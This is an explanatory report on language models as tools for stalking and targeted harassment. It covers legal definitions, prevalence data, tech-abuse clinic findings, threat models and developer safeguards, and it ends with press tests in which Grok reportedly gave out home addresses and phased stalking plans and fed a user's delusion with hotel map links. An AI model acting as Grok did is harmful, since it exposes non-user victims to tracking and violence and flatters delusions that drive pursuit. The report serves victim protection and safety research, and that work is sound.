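# Language models as tools for stalking and targeted harassment: threat models, tests and protections for victims

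## What stalking is and what a threat model contains

Stalking is a repeated course of unwanted conduct towards one person that causes fear or serious distress. It is a crime in every US jurisdiction, according to SPARC, the American Stalking Prevention, Awareness, and Resource Center. Stalkers have long followed people, waited outside their homes, telephoned them at night and pestered their relatives. Over the past few decades they have added email, social media and location trackers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also been able to use general assistants, chatbots built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each of these runs on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. An assistant that helps people with letters and homework can also help a stalker gather facts about someone, draft dozens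 of messages or talk at length about a grievance. The target is often a non-user victim, someone harmed through a product they do not use and whose logs they cannot see.

### A course of conduct

The definition requires repeated acts. Trinity College's *Stalking*, a page of one American college's conduct rules, sets the minimum at two and counts indirect acts as well as direct ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, applies a similar test in its national survey of violence. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Smith, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a person as a victim if the same perpetrator used any of a list of tactics on more than one occasion, and if the victim felt afraid, threatened or worried for anyone's safety, or received physical threats. The tactics may differ from one occasion to the next, so one text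 message and one visit count as repeated.

Neither definition requires any single act to look alarming. CDC's *Stalking*, an information page for the public, lists unwanted cards, letters, flowers and presents alongside following people and breaking into their cars. In CDC data from 2016 and 2017, about 30% of female stalking victims had received gifts or letters of this kind. If a former partner sends flowers to an address the recipient had kept from him, she learns that he has found her, even though the same flowers from a colleague would be a pleasant surprise. The florist can't tell these cases apart, and an assistant asked to help word a friendly birthday note usually can't either, because the note is made part of a campaign by the history between the two people, which the request usually leaves out.

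According to the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026), the fear condition can make prosecution difficult in England and Wales when a victim shows no fear or does not know about the stalking, which is one reason ministers want a new offence based on the stalker's behaviour.

Three other terms partly overlap with stalking. Targeted harassment is abuse aimed at a specific person, by one attacker or many, online or offline. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of digital tools to control, watch, harass or harm a person, often a partner or former partner. Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats by which one person dominates another. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) follows the sociologist Evan Stark in locating coercive control in mundane acts, such as checking up on a partner, cutting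 them off from others and managing the small details of their day. It can go on for years in a shared home without the abuser physically following the victim.

Doxxing means publishing or passing on someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. A single post is enough, so doxxing is not always stalking, but it can let many strangers harass one person. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, point out that doxxing combines surveillance with harassment, since somebody has to collect the details before releasing them. An assistant that can search the web would mainly help with the collecting.

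### The US federal offence

American federal law covers stalking in section 2261A of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. When the stalker works through electronic means, the offence has four elements:

- Intent: the person means to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put someone under surveillance in order to do one of those things.
- Means: the person uses the mail, an online service, an electronic communication system or some other facility of interstate or foreign commerce.
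- Conduct: the person engages in a course of conduct, not an isolated act.
- Effect: the conduct either puts the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or causes, attempts to cause or could reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Danger to close relatives and partners counts too. For the fear of death or injury, so does danger to a pet or a horse.

Under the wording on distress, a prosecutor can show that the conduct would reasonably be expected to cause distress, without proving that the victim actually suffered it. This matters for victims who keep their composure.

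Intent is the harder element for an outsider to judge. Someone who looks up an old classmate out of curiosity commits no offence under this section, even if a stalker would type the same search. The intent requirement also makes the section hard to apply to a company whose product a stalker used, since the company ordinarily has no wish to frighten anybody. Any responsibility the company has must come from other law.

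### How common stalking is

The most recent American figures come from the CDC survey, which 15,609 adults completed between September 2023 and September 2024. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), a library summary of the results, gives lifetime stalking rates of 22.5% for women and 9.7% for men, or about 28.8 million women and 11.9 million men. It also reports that 98.7% of the female victims felt afraid, threatened or concerned for their safety, which is close to true by definition because of how the survey counts victims. CDC reports a response rate of 16.5%, so the estimates depend heavily on statistical weighting.

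These numbers are much lower than those still widely cited. VAWnet reports that in the 2016/17 round, 31.2% of women and 16.1% of men had experienced stalking in their lifetimes. A lifetime rate can hardly drop by a third in seven years, because past victims still count. The likelier cause is a change in method, so the difference should not be read as a fall in stalking. Smith and colleagues describe a switch from telephone interviews to a mainly web-based questionnaire, with a new sampling frame and rewritten stalking questions.

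One-year figures vary even more. The Home Office estimates that England and Wales had about 1.9 million victims in the year to March 2026, or 3.9% of people aged 16 and over. For the United States in 2019, ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, a security trade association's digest of federal data, gives 3.4 million, or 1.3%. Yet the CDC's one-year estimates for 2016/17 were 6.9% of women and 4.1% of men. The context of the questions probably explains part of the gap. The CDC survey opens with questions about health, whereas the 2019 questions were added to a national crime survey, where people may not mention things they don't think of as crimes. Fewer than a third of the 2019 victims went to the police, so police and court records cover only a minority of cases.

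Most stalking is now partly digital, and SPARC puts the share of victims stalked with technology at 80%. Much of that technology is ordinary. Among people stalked this way in 2019, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, found that 66% had received unwanted calls or texts, 32% had a stalker who monitored them through social media, and 14% had a stalker who tracked them electronically. That survey ran three years before ChatGPT, so it gives a baseline for stalking without AI assistants. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reports on a German pilot survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and advice centres, who said that digital abuse came up in 51% of their counselling sessions. That figure comes from counsellors' reports about clients who had already sought help, so it cannot be generalised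 to the population.

### Who stalks, and why the motive matters

Only a minority of stalkers are strangers to their victims. Of female victims in the 2016/17 CDC data, 43.4% named a current or former partner as a stalker, 40.6% an acquaintance and 18.7% a stranger (some had more than one stalker). Relationship alone does not explain what a stalker wants, so clinicians also sort cases by motive. A widely used scheme with five types comes from the psychiatrist Paul Mullen and colleagues, who in 1999 described 145 stalkers seen at a forensic clinic in Australia.

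- The rejected stalker pursues someone after a relationship ends, usually a former partner, and wants reconciliation, revenge or both by turns.
- The resentful stalker feels wronged, by an employer or a doctor for instance, and wants to frighten the person held to blame.
- The intimacy-seeking stalker wants a loving relationship with someone who has offered none, and may hold a delusion that the love is mutual.
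- The incompetent suitor wants a date or a brief relationship and ignores or misreads the other person's lack of interest.
- The predatory stalker watches a victim in preparation for an attack, often a sexual one.

Motive helps in judging risk because the stalkers who make the most threats are not always the most likely to attack. In the Australian sample, resentful stalkers made more threats, but rejected and predatory stalkers committed more assaults. A predatory stalker has good reason to send no messages, so the victim may learn of the stalking only when attacked. Motive also affects what might end the pursuit. An incompetent suitor will often give up after a firm warning, but an intimacy seeker with a delusional belief may take the same warning as a test of devotion, and needs psychiatric treatment more than a warning. These patterns come from stalkers seen at a forensic clinic, and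 many stalkers never reach one.

Former partners deserve particular attention because stalking after a separation may increase the risk of violence, according to SPARC's fact sheet *Stalking & Intimate Partner Violence* (2023). Nation.Cymru's *Violence recorded in two-thirds of teenage relationship stalking cases in Welsh study* (2026) describes a detective's review of South Wales Police records from 2018 to 2022, in which 27 of 40 stalking cases between teenage partners included physical violence. People are more likely to call the police when there is violence, so the proportion across all teenage stalking is probably lower. Even so, the finding suggests that stalking between teenage partners is not mostly a matter of sending too many messages.

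### What a threat model contains

Security engineers use threat models to prepare for attacks. A threat model sets out who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and what would stop them. The standard checklists were designed for attacks on computer systems. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, lists six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. Turk and colleagues argue that such lists miss much of domestic abuse, because an abuser may use a product exactly as its makers intended and harm a person without harming the system. STRIDE has no obvious category for gaslighting, which means manipulating people into doubting their own memory or sanity.

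They propose a checklist, HARMS, for designers to use alongside the technical ones. It has five headings: harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions (limiting what another user can do), manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. They try it on a smart speaker.

- Attacker: one of two partners who share a home.
- Access: the attacker can speak to the speaker, which acts through the other partner's account and can edit that partner's calendar.
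- Goal: to make the other partner feel disorganised and unreliable.
- Harm: missed appointments and, in time, real doubt about their own memory.
- Countermeasure: a log of every change to the calendar, visible to both partners.

The access line shows why this countermeasure would fail. The attacker makes the changes through the victim's account, so the log would name the victim as the person who made them and give the attacker written evidence for the gaslighting. A better design would distinguish the attacker's voice from the victim's, or ask for confirmation on the victim's own phone. A threat model is useful because it shows a designer where a reasonable-looking fix would fail. It does not supply the fix, and Turk and colleagues concede that broad countermeasures are hard to identify for several of their headings. They also note that the field has few detailed descriptions of interpersonal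 attackers. The clinical types help fill that gap, as does the security researchers' concept of the intimate attacker, an abuser who knows the victim and may share a home or accounts with them.

The threat model changes when the tool is a general assistant. The attacker may be any of the five types. Their access consists of a text box, whatever the assistant can search, and what they already know about the victim, which is a great deal if they are a former partner. They don't need access to the victim's phone or accounts. The victim can seldom switch on a protective setting, because they have no account with the assistant. HARMS mostly focuses on systems that several people share, but here only the attacker uses the system, and most of the defence falls to the developer.

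### Where a developer can act

A developer can intervene at six points. The earliest is training, which shapes the model's general habits, including which requests it tends to refuse. Training affects every conversation, but teaching a model to refuse certain requests doesn't enable it to establish who is asking. If the model refuses too broadly, it also turns away people with legitimate requests, such as a victim who wants to know how easily a stalker could find her. This is called over-refusal.

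System instructions, which come next, are standing directions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's first message. A company can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model. They influence the model's behavior but don't guarantee it, and a persistent user can sometimes persuade the model to ignore them.

Input and output filters are separate programs that check the user's message and the model's answer. They can block a threat of violence but do badly with the birthday note, because nothing in its text is wrong.

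A developer can limit the tools and sources an assistant uses. It might block the sites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records such as addresses and the names of relatives, or stop the assistant from piecing together a private person's home address from scattered pages. These limits apply whatever reason the user gives, so someone who tells a plausible lie about a lost friend still cannot get the record through the assistant, though they can go to the broker directly.

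Account-level enforcement means warning, suspending or banning a user for conduct over time. It suits stalking better than any check on single messages because repetition defines the offence. Forty requests about the same woman over two months can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them. However, the company has to keep and examine conversations, which reduces everyone else's privacy, and a banned user can open a new account or move to a rival product.

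The last place is the response to outside reports. A victim, a relative or a police officer may know about things that are not in the chat logs, such as a court order or a plain request to be left alone. The company needs a reporting channel open to people without accounts, staff who read the reports, and a way to match each report to the right user in order to use that knowledge.

How a product behaves depends on all of these layers. Lyu and colleagues therefore left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and tested commercial chatbots as their providers run them, with their safety layers and default settings. When a stalker runs a downloaded model at home, the developer influences its behavior only through the original training, and the stalker can undo some of that with further training.

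## What tech-abuse clinics and security researchers know about abusers

Abusers used phones, shared accounts and social media against their partners long before they could use chatbots. Much of what researchers know about their methods comes from tech-abuse clinics, where someone trained in computer security goes through a victim's devices and accounts with her and tries to work out how the abuser is getting his information. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three such clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, Wisconsin.

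### How a clinic works

The New York clinic grew out of a research project at Cornell Tech. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers designed the procedure with the city's domestic violence office and refined it in 14 focus groups with 56 social workers, lawyers, police officers and other professionals. Case workers understood abuse but said they knew too little about computers. Commercial repair services knew too little about abuse, and could put a victim in danger by fixing a problem without a safety plan.

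A case worker or similar professional refers the client to the clinic. The consultants don't need her name, and someone who knows the history of the abuse stays involved after the consultation. At intake they ask what worries her most and let her lead. Her answer is often vague. Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019), in *Is my phone hacked?*, analysed consultations with 31 of the project's clients and found that people often spoke of being "hacked", which can mean anything from spyware to a guessed password. The consultants use a questionnaire to raise whatever she has left out, such as who pays for the phone, whether the abuser could guess her passwords, and whether the children carry devices between two homes. They also draw a diagram of the people, devices and accounts in her life, because the abuser may be getting in through a device nobody has mentioned, such as a child's tablet.

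The consultant then checks the client's devices. A program lists the apps on her phone and flags those that abusers have used to watch partners. It doesn't open her messages or photos. The consultant goes through the account settings by hand, since software can't determine whether a laptop with access to her email belongs to her, her daughter or her ex-husband.

The last stage is safety planning, and the client may go home with every setting unchanged, because an abuser who suddenly loses access may turn to physical violence to regain control. One paralegal told Havron and colleagues of cases where "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on". Deleting spyware can also destroy evidence, so the consultants suggest taking a photograph or screenshot first. They try to leave decisions to the client, for example by saying that she could change a password and explaining what that would do.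 A chatbot company that bans a stalker after his victim complains may provoke him in the same way, and it has no case worker to ask about the risk.

Each session took two or three researchers between 30 minutes and two hours. Sessions can also be difficult for everyone present. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* (2024) draws on interviews with consultants from three clinics, who described four challenges that arise from clients' traumatic stress.

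Victims who can't get an appointment often search the web, where official advice rarely covers the less visible kinds of abuse. Srirag, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, used language models to sort 52,605 pages from 306 Australian websites. Less than 1% of the pages about abuse dealt with covert surveillance, economic abuse or long-term controlling behaviour. Other victims may ask a chatbot, so Prakash and colleagues went on to test chatbots' advice.

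### What the first clients' devices showed

In a six-month field study, Havron and colleagues saw 44 clients, 43 of them women, who brought in 105 devices. Twenty clients thought the abuser had hacked an account or knew things he shouldn't. Eighteen had a more general fear of spyware or tracking. The consultants found at least one security problem for 23 of the 44 clients, and more than one for some of them.

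| What the consultants found | Clients |
|---|---|
| A password the abuser knew or could guess | 14 |
| An unknown device, or the abuser's, with access to an account | 12 |
| A phone plan shared with the abuser or paid for by him | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
| A tablet with its built-in protections removed | 1 |
| No problem | 19 |
| A problem that nobody could explain | 2 |

Clients worried a great deal about spyware, but the consultants seldom found any. The scanning program flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were false alarms and 61 were ordinary tools such as phone finders and child monitors. Clients recognised all but one of the 61. That app and two browser extensions were the only cases of possible spyware.

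Three in 44 is not a reliable estimate of how common spyware is among abused people. All but one of the clients had left the abuser, and most had since changed or reset their devices, which usually removes spyware. The sample was also limited to people in one city who had sought help because they were worried about technology. Guessable passwords are only a plausible explanation for what abusers knew, since the consultants could rarely prove that an abuser had used one. Still, it makes sense that spyware turned up less often than guessable passwords, because someone who can sign in as the victim has little need for spyware.

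### Attacks that need no technical skill

The clinic's questionnaire drew on an earlier study of what abusers do. Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker’s Paradise* (2018), held 11 focus groups with 39 women who had survived abuse by a partner, and interviewed 50 case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. They counted 27 types of attack and sorted them into four groups:

- Ownership: the abuser bought the phone or pays for the account, so he is its legal owner. Of the 89 participants, 27 described abusers who controlled a victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan.
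- Compromise: the abuser gets into the victim's own device or account by demanding the password, guessing it or picking up an unlocked phone.
- Harmful messages: the abuser calls, texts or posts, sometimes under a false name, or gets other people to do it. Twelve participants mentioned third parties, such as a new girlfriend who believes his version of events.
- Exposure: the abuser publishes intimate images or private facts, or threatens to, often to stop the victim from leaving or going to the police.

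Hardly any of this abuse takes skill. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Twenty-six spoke of abusers who "hacked" accounts, but these abusers usually knew the victim well enough to guess her password or answer her security questions. Freed and colleagues coined the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI for user interface) for this kind of attacker. He signs in with the correct password, like any legitimate user, and does only what the buttons on the screen allow.

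Knowing the victim also helps an abuser get past moderators. An attorney told the researchers about posts written in a private code, which the victim recognised as threats but nobody else would. A filter on a chatbot's output would miss such a post, just as it misses the friendly birthday note.

The counts show how many participants raised a subject, some of them in group discussions where one person's story prompts another's, so they can't be used as rates. The spyware counts are still consistent with the clinic's results. Fifteen participants suspected spyware, and the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

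Abusers who do use spyware can get it ready-made. For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues searched app stores and the web and used machine learning to identify apps that could be used to watch a partner. They found several hundred. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as child safety or theft protection but also let one person secretly watch another. Anti-virus programs generally failed to flag the dual-use apps, and app stores can't simply ban them. Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues point out in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022) that these apps are easy to get because they have legitimate uses. A general assistant is also dual-use, and has far more legitimate uses.

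### Where abusers ask for help

Abusers without technical skill can find instructions in online forums. For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) collected more than 200,000 posts from five public English-language forums. Two consisted almost entirely of advertising for spyware, and the other three were for people dealing with real or suspected infidelity. The researchers randomly sampled 250 threads from each of these three and judged 370 of the 750 relevant, meaning that somebody discussed using technology to invade a partner's privacy. The share of relevant threads ranged from 18% in a general support forum to 78% in one for "investigative equipment".

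People who asked for this kind of help wanted to read a partner's past messages, follow the partner's activity in real time, or identify the person the partner was seeing by name, address or vehicle registration. Web search is most relevant to the last goal, because the poster may never have met the other person and has no access to their phone, and so has to start from public information, as any stranger would.

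About a third of the relevant threads showed what Tseng and colleagues call escalation, in which someone asks a fairly harmless question and other members suggest ways to spy on the partner or to go further than before. In one thread the poster asked for emotional support, and within an hour another member had replied with several ways to invade the partner's privacy. Members discouraged spying in only a handful of threads, telling the poster that constant snooping was unhealthy, would wreck the relationship or could end in a criminal record. The researchers could not see how many posters acted on what they read, and closed groups may behave differently from public ones.

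An assistant can now do what the forums did, in seconds and in private. Nobody else is reading, so nobody will tell the user to stop unless the assistant does. Judging by these threads, an assistant that declined to help with the spying and talked about the relationship would do better than the forums usually did. But models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), and one that accepted a jealous man's suspicions as fact would encourage him, as some forum members encouraged posters.

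### Partners, strangers and crowds

The clinic studies are about partners and former partners. Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, in *SoK* (2021), compare them with other attackers. (SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", is a type of survey paper in computer security.) From more than 150 research papers and news reports they derived seven classes of online hate and harassment, which they tell apart mainly by what the attacker needs:

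- Surveillance, content leakage, and lockout and control all need privileged access to the victim's information, accounts or devices.
- Toxic content, such as insults and threats, needs only a way to reach the victim or an audience.
- Overloading needs amplification, for instance thousands of people who send messages at once.
- Impersonation needs an audience that believes the fake.
- False reporting needs an authority that believes the report, as when a caller invents a crime to send armed police to someone's home.

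An intimate attacker can do nearly everything on this list. A stranger may start with only a name or a username. In a crowd, each member may send only one message, so no single account shows a course of conduct even though the victim receives thousands of messages.

Doxxing gives strangers some of what a partner already knows. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,500 doxxing incidents, 90% of which exposed a postal address. They also place some information halfway between public and privileged, such as legal documents, which may be open to anyone but hard for most people to find. Search agents, language models that search the web over many steps and combine what they find, could make the most difference with this kind of information. By collecting scattered records, an agent might give a stranger part of what a former partner knows. It might also help a former partner recover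 some of the information he lost when the victim moved away.

Most defences against online abuse are designed for attackers who want money and need many victims. A company can often stop them by making each attempt cost more than it earns. Bellini, who studies abusive partners and the programmes that work with them, observes that tools against phishing and fraud can fail to account for the aims of someone set on coercion and control. Similarly, charging a monthly fee for a chatbot or capping its searches might deter a spammer but would do little to stop a man looking for one woman.

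Thomas and colleagues also surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018. Worldwide, 7% said they had been stalked online, 6% that someone they knew had hacked one of their accounts, and 4% that someone they knew had used spyware on them. In the United States, the figures were 5%, 3% and 1%. These numbers are rough, because respondents decided what counted as stalking and other American surveys from the same years produced figures from 7% to 18%. Still, attacks by acquaintances and partners appear common enough for designers to plan for.

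### Security checklists and the abuser at home

Standard security checklists miss much of domestic abuse. They go back to the CIA triad of the 1970s, which stands for confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system running). STRIDE is a more detailed descendant. Turk and colleagues compare it with Slupska and Tanczer's earlier list of abusers' methods: ownership-based access, compromised accounts and devices, harmful messages, exposure of information, and gaslighting. They find that STRIDE covers only compromise and exposure. It misses ownership-based access because a husband who owns his wife's phone account doesn't need to break into it, and it misses harmful messages because a system that delivers a cruel message intact is working correctly by a security engineer's standards.

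HARMS starts from harm to a person. The calendar attack is only one of those that Turk and colleagues worked out for the smart speaker, and they found others under all five headings:

- Harassment means causing distress through the product. The speaker can read out hateful messages or sound alarms in the middle of the night.
- Access and infiltration means getting into a system or extending the access one already has. With spoken commands, a resident may reach connected devices that he could not otherwise control.
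- Restrictions means cutting down what another user can do. Whoever sets up the speaker can give another adult a child's account.
- Manipulation and tampering means controlling someone through the product, for instance with blackmail or false evidence. Besides editing the calendar, a resident can delete the other person's alarms.
- Surveillance means observing someone without their knowledge. Apart from listening in, a resident can look up what other people have asked the speaker, a record that Turk and colleagues call "a likely source of personal information leaks".

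They ran STRIDE on the same speaker and found some threats that they had not found with HARMS, such as a disconnected mute button and malicious firmware. Both checklists led them to the changes to the calendar. They recommend using the two together, which seems right, though the evidence for HARMS is slight. Its inventors tried it on one device and did not test whether other designers find more threats with it than without it. A better argument for HARMS is how well it fits the attacks that survivors described to Freed and colleagues, although it has no separate heading for exposure of secrets, a whole group of attacks in those interviews.

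### HARMS applied to a text assistant

The following example extends Turk and colleagues' checklist to text chatbots, which they did not analyse. Suppose that two partners, one of them abusive, share a login to an assistant that can search the web and has a memory, meaning it stores facts from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. Because the victim also uses the assistant, the abuser has more information to exploit than if he were the only user.

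An assistant helps a harasser mainly by writing text. It can draft abusive messages, or polite ones that only the recipient would find frightening. The abuser still has to send them unless the assistant is connected to an email or messaging account. The drafts may stay in the shared chat history, where the victim could find them and photograph them as evidence.

An abuser who has the password to a victim's account can get into everything in it, including any linked email inbox or calendar. Changing the password will not keep him out for long if he can demand the new one, and if he pays for the subscription, he can claim the account as his own.

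The restrictions heading covers ways an abuser could limit the victim's access to the assistant. He could change the password or cancel the subscription, and where a product offers parental controls, he might use them on an adult victim, much like the child's account on the smart speaker. A victim who uses the assistant to translate letters or apply for jobs would notice the loss at once.

An abuser who can edit an assistant's stored memory could plant false facts about the victim, and the assistant might repeat them to her as if they came from an independent source. A shared history also doesn't record who typed each message, so he could hold conversations in her name and later present them as proof that she is unstable, for instance in a custody dispute. When the company enforces its rules at the account level, it treats everything in the account as one person's conduct. A suspension for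 his requests would therefore lock her out too, and a reviewer might mistake her frightened questions for his.

The worst problem is a form of surveillance in which an abuser reads the victim's conversations with a chatbot. A victim may ask whether her partner's behaviour is normal, how to get a protection order or where she could take the children, and she may explain her situation at length because a fuller account gets a better answer. Her partner can then open the history and read, in her own words, what she fears, what she has noticed and when she means to leave. Anyone signed in can also ask the assistant to summarise months of conversation. Phones can now warn people about an unknown Bluetooth tracker nearby, but a person who reads someone else's chats on a shared login may leave no sign.

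Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that they had collected evidence and their abusers had found and deleted it. One of them had kept hers as a journal on her own device.

Deleting conversations may not protect the victim. If the product stores memories separately, details from a deleted conversation may appear weeks later in an answer about something else. An empty history can also make the abuser suspicious. Some of the forum users whom Tseng and colleagues studied had noticed that a partner was sending fewer text messages and concluded that the partner had moved to another service. A temporary chat that is never saved to the history avoids both problems, as long as the victim knows about it before she starts typing and the abuser isn't monitoring the device itself.

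A separate PIN for the history doesn't protect a victim from someone who can force her to reveal it. Freed and colleagues considered a hidden second password that opens the real contents while the ordinary one shows something harmless, but they doubted that frightened people could manage it, and an abuser who knew of the feature might become suspicious. A list of signed-in devices would help a consultant, who could check it as the New York clinic checked email and social media accounts. Signing out an abuser's device alerts the abuser that someone has noticed the access, so this step too should wait for a safety plan.

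When a conversation turns to abuse, the assistant could warn the victim that other people with access to the account can read what she writes. The warning would have to appear before she describes her plans, and outside the conversation so that the abuser can't find it in the history. The safest course is to use an account and a device that the abuser has never touched. A new account may cost nothing, but professionals told Freed and colleagues that many victims can't afford a new phone.

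Which of these threats matters most depends on the stage of the abuse. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' experience of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. While the couple live together, the abuser has daily access to the survivor's chat history. During an escape, the history may contain her plans, and a single look could be enough for him to ruin them. Once she lives apart from him with a new phone and new accounts, he can no longer read what she asks, and the assistant's web search becomes more useful to him.

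## Finding a home address: the tests of Grok in December 2025

A former partner who no longer shares a home or passwords with the victim may not know where she lives. In December 2025 the technology news site Futurism tested how far Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would help someone find a person's home address. An exchange on X, the social network where Grok answers questions in public, prompted the test. On 29 November a user asked about the place in a picture, and Grok replied with the home address of a well-known media figure. Futurism reported more than 1.3 million views.

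### Thirty-three names

In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a test in which the article's publisher gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Each request contained little more than the name, with no reason for asking.

| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| A correct, current home address | 10 |
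| A correct but outdated home address | 7 |
| A correct workplace address | 4 |
| Details of other people | about 12 |
| A refusal | 1 |

(The rows add up to 34, so either the dozen is approximate or one name belongs in two rows.)

When Grok failed to find the right person, it often listed several people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then prompted the user for more information to narrow the search. A former partner could easily provide it because he knows the victim's age, old addresses and relatives' names. An angry stranger who lacks these details might go to the wrong house.

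Grok's answers also included unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and lists of family members with their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. A victim who has kept her own address off the web can't keep her parents' addresses off it too.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

This was a small journalistic test, so even if the 33 names were a random sample, the true rate of correct current addresses could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The names probably weren't random, and the article doesn't explain how the reporters chose them or checked the addresses. People with unusual names are easier to find, so a different list might have given quite different results. The test is much better evidence that Grok had no working safeguard against such requests, because a chatbot that normally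 refused them would be very unlikely to refuse only once in 33 attempts.

The case also appears in the OECD's public database of AI incidents as *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*. That entry is an AI-generated classification of press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

### Plans for following someone

A few days later the site asked Grok for help with following people. *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that the bluntest question was how a stalker would stalk a former partner. Grok answered with a plan in phases, from secret tracking and phone surveillance to blackmail and finally physical violence, and recommended particular surveillance products. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same requests, sometimes by refusing outright and sometimes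 by encouraging the user to seek mental health care.

Victims and the people who advise them need to know what stalkers do, but Harrison Dupré argues that they already have plenty of published material and that Grok's level of detail was more useful to a stalker. The product recommendations are hard to defend as educational.

Few stalkers would describe themselves as stalkers to a chatbot, so the other requests are more realistic. A tester said they wanted to "surprise" an invented girl at school, and Grok offered a plan for learning her timetable and running into her as if by chance. The plan became more specific as the tester added details about her. In another conversation, the tester claimed that a world-famous singer was their girlfriend and had been ignoring them. Grok reassured them that she would be in touch, and later sent map links to hotels where she appeared to be staying. The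 same replies would have supported an intimacy-seeking stalker's delusion of mutual love and given them places to look for her.

Grok declined to help the tester meet a professional athlete at his home. The refusal did not protect most of the information a stalker would want, because Grok still described where the athlete lived and suggested other places in his daily routine to run into him.

These were individual conversations, and the article doesn't give the number of attempts or show the other chatbots' full replies. xAI had not answered by publication. Its acceptable use policy prohibits stalking and doxing, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

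### From public record to chatbot answer

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, points out that Grok's answers in Futurism's screenshots cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses.

People-search companies, a type of data broker, copy public records, link each one to a named person and sell the resulting profiles online, often for a few dollars or less and rarely with any serious check on the buyer. When someone gives a chatbot a name, its search tool retrieves pages from these sites, perhaps along with social media profiles and workplace websites. The model can then compare ages, cities and relatives, merge the records that seem to describe the same person and present the most likely result. xAI did not comment, so this matching step is inferred from Grok's answers, but it would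 explain why Grok returned outdated addresses and the wrong people.

Matching records to a person is difficult even with more information than a name. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) studied companies that look for a customer's personally identifiable information (PII) at data brokers and ask for its removal. The 71 participants gave these services at least their full name, an email address and a city, but only 41.1% of the records the services found were about the right person. Someone looking at a broker's website can see several candidates, but a chatbot may present one of them as the answer.

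A model can also learn an address during training and repeat it without any search. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that this can happen even after the person has had the address removed from the web.

### The objection that the information was already public

If brokers already sell these addresses, readers may fairly ask what harm a chatbot does by repeating them. Novak (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that American cities once gave every household a book listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and that people considered this normal.

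Sherman replies that effort, cost and distance used to protect people whose details were technically public. To get an address from a paper file, a stalker had to know roughly where the victim lived, visit a government office, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. With a people-search site, he needs only her name and perhaps an approximate age, and he can search from anywhere in the country. A stalker using a phone book also had to know which city's book to open, and it didn't list a woman's previous homes or her children.

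This reply is a stronger argument against data brokers than against chatbots, because brokers had removed most of these obstacles before Grok existed. *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the perpetrator of a 2025 killing spree in Minnesota had collected information on his intended victims from about a dozen data brokers. A chatbot's refusal would probably not have stopped someone that determined.

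Still, a chatbot removes some of the remaining effort. He and colleagues note that most brokers charge for detailed records, and Harrison Dupré describes the sites as crowded and confusing. Grok's free version searched them and compared the results with other sources in a single step. That probably makes little difference to a stalker willing to spend money and a weekend searching, but it could matter more for someone who is angry late at night and would have given up at the first payment page. Nobody has measured how many people belong to each group.

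Harrison Dupré writes that American people-search sites operate in a legal grey area but generally do not violate federal privacy law. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* explains that in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people control over their personal data even when it is online, including the right to correct or withdraw it.

### Tests since December 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with 33 names. The later evidence is thinner and doesn't all point the same way.

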